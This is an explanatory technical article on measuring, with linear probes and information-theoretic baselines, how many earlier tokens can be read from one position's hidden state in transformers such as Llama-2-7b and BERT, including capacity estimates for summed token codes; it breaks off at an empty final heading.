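# Reading earlier tokens from a single position in a transformer, layer by layer

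## What it means to read earlier tokens from one position

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It receives text as a sequence of small units called tokens and keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the sequence. The network updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from some positions to others, so the vector at one position comes to depend on tokens elsewhere in the text. Researchers train small classifiers on vectors from different layers to measure how many of those tokens can be identified from a single vector.

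### From text to vectors

Tokens are often smaller than words. A tokenizer splits text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to compass directions. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens when capitalized and four when not. Vocabularies differ in size, from about 32,000 entries in Llama-2-7b to 128,000 in Llama-3-8b, so the same sentence can take more tokens in one model than in another.

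The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table learned during training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position. Each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The value of the stream at position *t* after layer *ℓ* is a hidden state, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$.

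A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give equations for both. Slightly simplified, and without the rescaling that modern models apply before each step, they are:

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{OV}$$

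$$h_t^{(\ell)} = m_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}\big(m_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights and its own matrix. For position *t*, a head gives each position *j* within its reach a weight $a_{t,j}$, and the weights add up to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by its matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at *t*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine which positions contribute, are separable from the matrix, which determines what parts of their vectors are added and in what form. The simplest way for an earlier token to enter a vector is through a previous-token head, which puts nearly all its weight on the position just before.

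Unlike attention, the MLP takes input only from the residual stream at its own position. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. It can recombine or cancel what is already in the vector, but it cannot bring in anything from another position.

### Before the first attention layer

In the equations above, vectors from other positions appear only in the attention sum, so before the first attention layer the vector at position *t* contains no information about any other token. It depends only on the token at that position (its "own token") and, in some models, on the position's number.

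A classifier can nevertheless name the preceding token from this vector some of the time, because language is predictable in both directions. If the own token is "Obama", a classifier that always answers "Barack" will often be right. If the own token is "the", thousands of tokens could have come before it and the best single answer is usually wrong. Write $x_t$ for the own token and $v$ for a vocabulary entry. In a model that adds no position information to its embeddings, no classifier working from the embedding can then do better on average than

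$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v} P(x_{t-1} = v \mid x_t)\Big],$$

which is the accuracy of always naming the own token's most frequent predecessor. The information in such an answer comes from the statistics of the training text, and the vector supplies only the own token.

Elhage and colleagues make the same point in the forward direction with a zero-layer transformer, a model that embeds a token and predicts the next one directly from that embedding. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best reproduce bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another.

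Position information can sometimes identify an earlier token before any attention has taken place. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, the starting vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two input texts. Every BERT input begins with the same special marker, so the starting vector at the second position is enough to identify the preceding token with certainty.

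Even after attention begins, a classifier can still guess earlier tokens from the position's own token at every layer where that token remains readable. Its accuracy therefore means little without a baseline.

### Which tokens can reach a position

The attention sum above runs only over positions up to and including *t*. This restriction is called the causal mask, and transformers that have it, such as GPT and Llama models, are called causal models. The vector at the tenth position can hold information about the first ten tokens but not the eleventh. Feucht and colleagues note that at "Space" in "The Space Needle", a causal model doesn't yet have the information to distinguish the tower in Seattle from a space station, so what it has learned about the tower has to gather at a later token.

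Depth, as well as the mask, limits what a position can read. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) explains that the state at layer *ℓ* can draw on earlier positions' states only from lower layers. A token's embedding is available from the start, so a single attention step can carry it any distance. A result that the model computes at an earlier position in layer 5, such as the recognition that two tokens form a name, can reach later positions only from layer 6 onwards.

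A causal model is trained to predict the next token. At each position, it multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. This objective doesn't directly reward keeping the position's own token or earlier tokens readable from the hidden state. Information about them remains there only if it helps with prediction, at this position or at a later position that draws on this one, or if no layer has removed it.

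In a bidirectional model, such as the standard example, BERT, each position can attend to the whole sequence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that the model's architecture is nearly identical to that of the first GPT model apart from the attention mask. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. Training BERT to predict the next token would be pointless because attention could copy it from the input. Devlin and colleagues therefore pick 15% of positions at random and train the model to predict the original tokens there. They replace the token with a mask token at 80% of the chosen positions and with a random token at 10%, and leave it unchanged at the remaining 10%, or 1.5% of all positions. At an unchanged position the correct output is the token already there, so BERT, unlike a causal model, gets some direct training in reproducing its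 input token.

### Probes and offsets

The classifiers that researchers train on hidden states are called probes. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, working with image classifiers. A linear probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(W h + b),$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the probe's own trainable numbers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network under study stays frozen, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without affecting what they measure.

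To read tokens, one lets the probe's possible answers be the whole vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination of layer and offset, where the offset is the distance from the probed position to the token that the probe should name. Take the sentence "Rain fell on Paris", with one token per word, and probe the hidden state at "on":

| Offset | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
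| Token | Rain | fell | on | Paris |

Offsets count tokens, not words. At "astern", the last token of "northeastern", offsets −1 to −3 are "he", "ort" and "n", so a probe that reads three tokens back is still reading part of the same word.

Offset +1 means different things in causal models and BERT. In a causal model, the vector at "on" is computed without access to the next token, "Paris", so a probe that outputs "Paris" is relying on a prediction. In BERT, attention can access "Paris" and may have copied it into the vector.

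A linear probe measures how easily a simple device can extract a piece of information, not whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same photograph as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly enough to escape.

They also point out that in an ordinary layered network, information about the input can only shrink from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output only from the layer below. This does not hold for a single position in a transformer, because the next hidden state at *t* also depends on the current hidden states at other positions. A token that is absent from the vector at one layer can therefore appear in it at the next. Read-out accuracy at offset −1 can rise with depth because a layer has added information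 from other positions, and also because it has made information already in the vector easier to read.

A related tool, the logit lens, needs no training. It rescales a hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix. The resulting scores show which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

The logit lens is poorly suited to finding earlier tokens because it uses the output matrix, which serves next-token prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and output matrices mostly involve a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so the rest can hold information about other tokens that the lens would miss. The lens is also unreliable for reading next-token predictions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM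 and OPT-125M, its top answer in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next token. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues in detail that the stream's additive structure doesn't guarantee that the lens will work, because later layers respond non-linearly to what they receive, so a middle state need not approximate the final one.

### What there is to find out

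One part of the question is reach, the number of positions back a probe can read before its accuracy falls to that of guessing from the token at the current position. Another is depth, since a token may be readable at some layers and unreadable at others.

Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, and they report hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a multi-token word or name, linear probes for that token and the ones before it lose accuracy sharply in the early layers, an effect known as token erasure. This drop could mean that the model has deleted the information about those tokens, or that it has re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

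### Why it matters

Much research on the inner workings of language models assumes that the vector at a position represents the token there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) lists three practices that depend on this assumption. Some researchers draw attention weights as arrows between words, although the weights connect vectors that already mix several words. Others add up the attention that a position receives across layers, although the position's content may differ from layer to layer. Still others probe a vector for properties of its word without checking how much information about the word remains in the vector.

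*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still describes each hidden state as a summary of the token at its position together with context. Anthropic notes that sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for breaking a hidden state into a short list of active features, work on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, avoid calling hidden states "embeddings" because they believe the residual stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token".

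Other work makes nearly the opposite assumption. To judge a whole piece of text, researchers often read only the hidden state at its last token. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes this as one of two common choices. Researchers use this position because it has attended to everything before it, but the vector may not retain much of that text.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue against the "token continuity assumption", their term for the idea that a vector still represents its own token as it passes through the layers. They found that by the middle layers the hidden state no longer pointed in much the same direction as the token's original embedding. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vector's direction can change a lot and the token can still be identified by anyone who has learned how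 it changed.

Brunner and colleagues had already shown this for BERT-base. Comparing a vector directly with the input embeddings identified its own token well up to layer 4, then got steadily worse. With a trained linear map, they could still identify the token in 93% of cases at the last layer, though the map had an easier task than a full probe because it only had to choose among the tokens of the same input, 58 on average. They also estimated how strongly each input token influenced each vector. The own token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the own token at about 30% of positions. Evidently, a vector's own token can be identified from it with high accuracy even when most of the influence on the vector came from other tokens.

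## Setting up the probe and its baselines

To measure how many earlier tokens one vector contains, researchers train a separate probe for each layer and offset and test it on new text. The hardest part is then comparing each probe's accuracy with what a probe could score without finding those tokens in the vector.

### The procedure

An early experiment of this kind used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained a classifier to use the hidden state at one word to identify the word a fixed number of steps away. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in their text.

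The procedure for transformers is much the same. The experimenter chooses a model, a body of ordinary text, and the offsets and layers to cover. Feucht and colleagues drew their text from the Pile, a large public collection. They used 428,000 tokens to train the probes, 279,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and 273,000 for testing. In Llama-2-7b they trained 170 probes, covering offsets −3 to +1 at 34 depths: the embeddings, the output of each of the 32 layers, and the network's final output. Each probe took six to eight hours on one graphics processor, so the full set needs more than 1,000 hours of processor time.

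The test text should come from documents not used to train the probe. Positions in the same document share names, phrases and much of their context, so a random split by position would let the probe train on near-copies of its test cases. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) had this problem in an earlier version of *Inside the Loop*, which studies small transformers that follow a chain of links through a list. Each prompt contained five queries about the same list, and they split the data by query, so queries from one prompt could appear in both the training and test sets. They later split by prompt, with 4,000 prompts for training the probes and 1,000 for testing, though some of their results still use the old split.

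It also helps to test every offset on the same positions. The third token of a text has no token three places back, so the offset −3 figure would otherwise come from a slightly different set of positions than the offset −1 figure.

### A classifier over the whole vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues' probe has a separate row of weights for each vocabulary entry. Llama-2-7b has 4,096-dimensional vectors and 32,000 vocabulary entries, so each of its probes has about 131 million weights. Llama-3-8b has vectors of the same width but 128,000 entries, so each of its probes has about 524 million.

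Each Llama-2-7b probe therefore has about 300 weights for every token of training text, which is plenty of capacity for memorizing. Each vocabulary entry is the right answer only about 13 times in training on average, and because a few common tokens make up much of any text, many entries are the answer once or never. The probe cannot learn to predict a token that was never an answer in training. For Llama-3-8b the average is about three, so lower accuracy on that model could come from too few examples rather than from information missing from its vectors.

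### A map into embedding space

Brunner and colleagues used a much smaller probe for BERT. It is a single 768 × 768 matrix, with about 590,000 weights, that converts a hidden state into a vector of the same kind as BERT's input vectors. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the closest input vector from the same text. They trained the probe on 408 short texts with 21,723 tokens in total, split by sentence.

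This probe stores nothing about individual tokens, so it can identify a token that never appeared in training, as long as the token is among the candidates taken from the text. However, BERT's input vectors include a position embedding, so a match can succeed partly on position. At offset −1, the map could in principle learn to convert "position 10" into "position 9" and find the right neighbour without any information about which token is there. Searching among token embeddings alone would prevent this.

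Brunner and colleagues also checked whether they had enough training data, because a low score might only mean that the probe needed more examples. At layer 11, a non-linear version of their probe identified 74% of tokens when trained on half the data, 81% on nine-tenths and 82% on all of it. Accuracy had nearly levelled off, which suggests that more data would change little.

### Why their accuracies cannot be compared

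A random guess is right 0.003% of the time (1 in 32,000) over Llama-2-7b's vocabulary, and about 1.7% of the time (1 in 58) within one of Brunner and colleagues' texts.

The difference between the tasks is larger than these chance levels suggest. Suppose a vector contains enough information to narrow the preceding token down to 100 equally likely vocabulary entries, such as names of animals. A classifier over the whole vocabulary must guess among those 100 and is right 1% of the time. A search within the sentence has only 57 wrong candidates to rule out, and most of them are not animals. If those 57 were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, the search would be right about 92% of the time. Real sentences repeat common words, so the true figure would differ, but the same information can still give accuracy near 0% on the first task and near 100% on the second.

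The size of the probe and the number of candidates are separate choices. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, combined a small probe with a large set of candidates. Like Brunner and colleagues, they trained a square matrix that maps hidden states towards input embeddings, but they scored the result against every embedding in the vocabulary. They started the matrix as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and added a weak penalty for moving away from it. They used this probe only for a position's own token, but it would work for other offsets too. Its accuracies would have the same chance level as those of a full vocabulary classifier, but the two probes would differ in how much they can memorize.

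### What the own token gives away

Random guessing is too weak a baseline because some tokens are much more common than others. A probe that always predicts the most frequent token, such as a comma, can be right a few per cent of the time. This is about a thousand times better than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, though the probe has learned only which token is most common.

The token at the probed position allows much better guesses about the previous token, such as "New" before "York". To measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from such guesses, one can train the same kind of probe on the embedding layer, which is included in Feucht and colleagues' set of 34 depths. A lookup table of each token's most frequent predecessor in the training data gives a second estimate. Zhang and Bowman used a similar table for part-of-speech tags, always answering with the word's most frequent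 tag in the training data. If the table beats the embedding-layer probe, the probe has not learned everything the current token implies about the previous one, and the table is the fairer baseline.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with millions of weights might also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an LSTM-based language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

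A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on real tags was therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

This control does not carry over directly to reading tokens. At offset 0, the right answer is already a fixed function of the current token, so assigning each token a fixed random token as its answer makes the task no harder. Selectivity would therefore be near zero even where a probe reads the current token perfectly. At offset −1, the control may be easier than the real task, because "the" would always have the same predecessor instead of the thousands it has in real text. Selectivity could then be negative in early layers. Hewitt and Liang got a slightly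 negative value, −0.7, for one probe on a different task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on.

Many researchers now use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across individual examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. Sesodia and colleagues subtract a shuffled-label probe's accuracy from the real probe's and call the result selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang, although Hewitt and Liang's control measures something different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control as random labels for inputs and doesn't distinguish the two versions. Example-level shuffling destroys every link between vector and label, including the link through the position's own token. For token reading, a shuffled-label probe should therefore do little more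 than predict frequent tokens, and a much higher score would suggest a fault in the data or the code. The control also shows how far accuracy can stray from chance. With 16 possible answers, Sesodia and colleagues' shuffled-label probes should have scored about 6%, but the highest reached 19%.

A more targeted version shuffles labels within groups. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels.

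For tokens, the equivalent would be to shuffle the preceding tokens among all cases with the same own token. The "York" cases would keep their high share of "New", but the labels would no longer match the sentences they came from. A probe trained and tested on these labels can predict them only from the information about the own token that remains in the layer. The difference between its accuracy and the real probe's shows how much the other information in the vector contributes. This works only for own tokens that appear many times in the data, since a token that appears once has no other case to swap labels with.

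*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks, arguing that attaching random labels to word types creates a trivial problem unlike natural language, for which the best model is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. This probe reached 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe, so that a probe's complexity counts against it.

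### Untrained models

Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. Anything a probe can read from it does not depend on what the real model learned.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to predict which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on which earlier ones. When the model's weights were random, the probe still scored 0.755, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect performance gets 1. A probe that received only the positions of the calls scored 0.792. The untrained network was evidently passing on position information, which made the task look partly solved.

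An untrained model can score higher than a trained one when a probe predicts input tokens, so its score is not a lower bound. Zhang and Bowman found that LSTMs with random weights beat every trained model at identifying neighbouring words. Random weights may pass the input along with little selection, whereas training can lead a network to drop details it doesn't need. A trained transformer that scores below an untrained one may still be able to copy tokens between positions, so it makes more sense to report the untrained score alongside the others than to subtract it.

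The score also depends on the position the probe reads from. A model with random weights usually spreads attention almost evenly over the available positions. In a causal model, the preceding token therefore gets about a tenth of the attention at position 10 and about a thousandth at position 1,000.

### Start markers and familiar phrases

Llama models place a special start-of-sequence token before every text. At the first real token, the right answer for offset −1 is always this marker, so probes predict it easily. This has a negligible effect on measured accuracy in long documents but a large one in short prompts. Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on prompts about facts, 55% of which began with the subject, such as a person or place. They removed these prompts when testing first subject tokens. Otherwise, a probe that always predicted the marker would have scored 55%. At offset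 −2, the same problem affects the second real token.

Familiar phrases can also make a probe's results misleading. If its training text often contains "Eiffel Tower", the probe may learn to answer "Eiffel" whenever the vector resembles those from the end of that phrase. A correct answer would then show that the vector identifies the phrase, but not that it represents preceding tokens in a form that works for new combinations. Feucht and colleagues therefore counted how often the token sequences in their test set appeared in the probes' training text. The median was zero for both subjects and other sequences, and their main result held after they removed the few non-subject sequences that appeared often.

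### Usable information

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's top answer is right. A probe that gives the right token a 40% chance and a wrong one 45% scores the same as a probe that gives the right token almost no chance. Log-loss, which training minimizes, is more sensitive because it depends on the probability *p* that the probe gives the right token. The loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so it is one bit at 50%, two bits at 25%, and about 15 bits for an even guess over 32,000 tokens. An even guess over 58 candidates has a loss of only 5.9 bits, so a probe that chooses within a sentence can't show as much information as one that chooses from the whole vocabulary.

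Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the saving in log-loss into a general measure. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors one allows, for instance all linear probes. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it receives *X*, and $\varnothing$ means that it receives nothing. The measure is never negative, because the set must include predictors that ignore their input, and it is zero when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. Unlike standard mutual information, it can increase through computation alone, as when someone decrypts a message.

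For earlier tokens, the baseline should be how well a probe can predict them from the position's own token, rather than from an empty input. Subtracting the embedding-layer probe's score from each layer's score can hide what attention has added if the own token becomes harder to read with depth. A deep layer might gain information about the preceding token from attention but lose the information about its own token that supports guesses such as "New" before "York". The two changes could cancel out, and the layer would seem to have gained nothing.

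Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives the own token's embedding $e(x_t)$ followed by zeros, and the other receives the embedding followed by the hidden state *h*. Applied to the token *k* places back, their measure is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to x_{t-k} \mid x_t) = H_{\mathcal{V}}\big(x_{t-k} \mid e(x_t)\big) - H_{\mathcal{V}}\big(x_{t-k} \mid e(x_t),\, h\big).$$

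Conditional probing measures only what the hidden state adds to the embedding, without penalizing it for omitting information the embedding already supplies. This can change how layers compare. With plain subtraction, Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in ELMo's first layer and 0.16 in its second. With conditional probing, they measured 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline.

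We have to estimate both losses from held-out text, and neither probe will be the best possible. An overfitted hidden-state probe makes the vector look less informative than it is, and the estimated information can fall below zero. A poorly trained baseline makes the vector look more informative. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the number of examples grows and is looser for more complex sets of predictors. This is a concern for vocabulary classifiers because adding the embedding as a second input doubles a Llama-2-7b probe to about 262 million weights.

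### Counting readable offsets

There is no standard threshold for turning these measurements into a number of tokens. Sesodia and colleagues call a result decodable when selectivity reaches 0.5. For earlier tokens, a reasonable rule is to count an offset as readable at a given layer if the hidden state saves at least one bit per token over the own token alone, on documents the probe was not trained on. A one-bit saving doubles the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token. The saving should also stay above zero across repeated random resamples of the test documents. The reach at that layer is the number of consecutive offsets, starting from −1, that pass. If a study reports only accuracies, the nearest substitute is the accuracy gap between the probe and an embedding-layer probe at the same offset.

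The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. They describe one middle layer of a causal model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, excluding cases where the answer is the start marker. The most frequent token makes up 4% of the text.

| Offset | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from own token alone | Loss from own token alone | Loss with hidden state added | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
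| −1 | 64% | 19% | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| −2 | 17% | 12% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| −3 | 10% | 9% | 8.9 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

Raw accuracy overstates how many earlier tokens can be read from the hidden state. It gives a count of three, since even the 10% at offset −3 is more than 3,000 times the rate of random guessing and over twice the share of the most frequent token. But a probe that receives only the position's own token gets 9% at that offset, and adding the hidden state lowers the loss by just a tenth of a bit. The hidden state raises the typical probability of the right token by a factor of about 24 at offset −1, but only 1.6 at offset −2. The corrected count is one token, but it would be two with a threshold of half a bit, so a count of readable tokens means little without its threshold.

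## How many tokens one vector could hold

A count of one or two readable tokens is low only if the vector could hold more. In an idealized model of a hidden state, a linear probe can read about 200 tokens from a vector with 4,096 dimensions and about 37 from a BERT-base vector.

### A sum of token codes

Attention adds vectors from other positions to the residual stream, so the simplest model of a hidden state is a sum with one term per token. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes the residual stream this way but warns that real models only approximate it.

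Give each vocabulary entry *v* a code *e*(*v*), a random direction in *d* dimensions with length one. Let the vector at position *t* be the sum of the codes of the last *K* tokens, including the position's own:

$$h = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k\, e(x_{t-k})$$

Here $R_k$ is a random rotation, different for each offset. Without the rotations, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same sum, so no probe could recover the order.

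To read the token *k* places back, undo that offset's rotation and take the dot product with every code in the vocabulary:

$$\text{score}_k(v) = e(v) \cdot R_k^{\top} h$$

The entry with the highest score is the answer. This is a linear probe whose rows of weights are the rotated codes.

For the right token, the code's dot product with itself contributes 1. The other *K* − 1 terms are dot products between unrelated unit vectors, which average zero and have variance 1/*d*. The right token therefore scores 1 plus some noise. A wrong token's score is only noise from *K* unrelated terms, so it averages zero with variance *K*/*d*.

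The probe fails when any wrong token outscores the right one, and there are |*V*| − 1 of them, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The highest of |*V*| draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln |V|}$ standard deviations above the average. Setting that height equal to 1 gives the number of tokens at which the best wrong score catches up with the right one:

$$\sqrt{2 \ln |V|}\,\sqrt{K/d} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = \frac{d}{2 \ln |V|}$$

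Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 vocabulary entries, so *K* is about 197. BERT-base has 768 dimensions and roughly 30,500 entries, so *K* is about 37. Doubling the width doubles the limit, but vocabulary size has little effect because the limit depends only on its logarithm. Llama-3-8b's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, but its limit is still 174.

The same result can be stated as a share of the vector. The codes are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of the sum is about *K*, and each token accounts for 1/*K* of it. A token is then at the limit when its share of the squared length is

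$$\frac{2 \ln |V|}{d},$$

which is about 0.5% for Llama-2-7b and 2.7% for BERT-base. This version is more useful for real hidden states, because the rest of the vector can contain anything, as long as it looks like random noise to the probe.

### How accuracy falls as tokens are added

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out the exact accuracy for a model of this kind. In their networks, each step rotates the current state and adds the code of a new symbol, so a symbol from *k* steps ago has gone through *k* rotations. When *K* is large, the chance of naming a symbol correctly is

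$$p = \int \varphi(z)\,\Big[\Phi\big(z + \sqrt{d/K}\big)\Big]^{|V|-1} dz,$$

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability of a draw below a given value. The expression in brackets is the chance that one wrong token scores lower than the right one, and the exponent requires this of all of them. The formula holds for any distribution of random codes, and it matched their simulations with several types.

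Evaluating it for the two models gives these figures:

| Accuracy | Tokens in 4,096 dimensions | Share of squared length each | Tokens in BERT-base | Share of squared length each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95 | 1.1% | 18 | 5.6% |
| 65% | 197 | 0.5% | 37 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 240 | 0.4% | 45 | 2.2% |
| 19% | 400 | 0.25% | 75 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 188 | 0.5% |

The limit of 197 tokens thus falls partway through a gradual decline in accuracy. Errors become noticeable at about half that number, and some tokens are still readable at twice that many.

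Frady and colleagues found that a trained probe, which can adjust for codes that happen to overlap, beats the simple dot product only when the number of tokens times the vocabulary size is no larger than about *d*. With 32,000 vocabulary entries, a single token already exceeds that limit. Training the codes along with the read-out didn't help with larger vocabularies either.

### Where the assumptions fail

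*Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) notes that pretrained word embeddings overlap too much to satisfy the conditions that random codes meet. Similar codes are easier to confuse. With 197 tokens in a 4,096-dimensional vector, a particular unrelated token outscores the right one about once in 1,600 cases, but a near-synonym whose code has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the right one does so about once in 26. The estimate based on random codes is therefore too high when the exact token must be identified.

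But overlap doesn't always reduce the number of recoverable words. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) used a non-linear method to recover words from averages of real word vectors. The method could recover around 20 words in general, but more than 90 when they were all near neighbours of one word.

Assuming a separate rotation for each offset is also optimistic, because a transformer may use the same map for more than one. If two offsets share a map, a probe may detect both tokens without being able to tell which came first.

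The estimate is also too high because it assumes equal weights, which allow the most tokens to reach the threshold at once. If every token instead fades by a constant factor with each step in a very long text, a formula from Frady and colleagues implies that at most about 73 tokens can stay above the 0.5% threshold. This maximum occurs when each step reduces a token's weight by about 0.7%. But unequal weights also make the strongest tokens easier to read. A vector can contain traces of a thousand tokens, and the preceding token can still be read from it perfectly if that token has a large enough share.

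Assuming that the vector contains only tokens probably inflates the estimate most. A hidden state also carries information for the model's next prediction, which is noise to the probe. If earlier tokens account for only a tenth of the vector's squared length, the limit falls from 197 to about 20 in Llama-2-7b and from 37 to about 4 in BERT-base.

The estimate is too low in one respect, because it treats every vocabulary entry as equally likely. If the surrounding text narrows a token down to 100 candidates, the limit in 4,096 dimensions rises to about 445. With Brunner and colleagues' average of 58 candidates, BERT-base's limit would be about 95 instead of 37.

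### Non-linear decoders and worst cases

A linear probe reads each token separately and treats the others as noise. Another kind of decoder can identify the clearest token, subtract its code from the vector, and repeat the process on what remains. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoders on sums of random codes in 500 dimensions. The best combined this subtraction with a search for a small set of codes that together approximate the whole vector. It extracted 1.26 bits per dimension with 100 possible symbols and 1.40 with five, compared with earlier records of 0.60 and 1.20, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest decoder.

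Kleyko and colleagues did not test a vocabulary of 32,000, but if 1.26 bits per dimension were also possible with one that large, 4,096 dimensions would hold about 345 tokens.

All these figures describe typical combinations of tokens. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that to guarantee a linear read-out works for every combination, including those that interfere most, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of items present at once, ignoring logarithms. Twice as many tokens would need about four times the width, whereas in the random model they need only twice. With non-linear decoding, the same guarantee requires only roughly proportional growth. The random model is the better guide to average accuracy because ordinary text is not chosen to cause interference, but the read-out will be much less accurate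 than average on some sentences.

### The counting bound

No decoder can recover more information than the vector's numbers contain. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits, enough for about 4,400 tokens at 15 bits each. This is about 22 times the linear estimate.

The bound is loose because a network cannot reliably use all of those bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) replaces the 16 bits with the number of levels a reader can distinguish, and the width with the number of dimensions in effective use. With 16 distinguishable levels per number, or 4 bits, the limit drops to about 1,100 tokens. How much of that capacity is usable still depends on what wrote the vector and what reads it.

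### Fitting 1,568 tokens into one input vector

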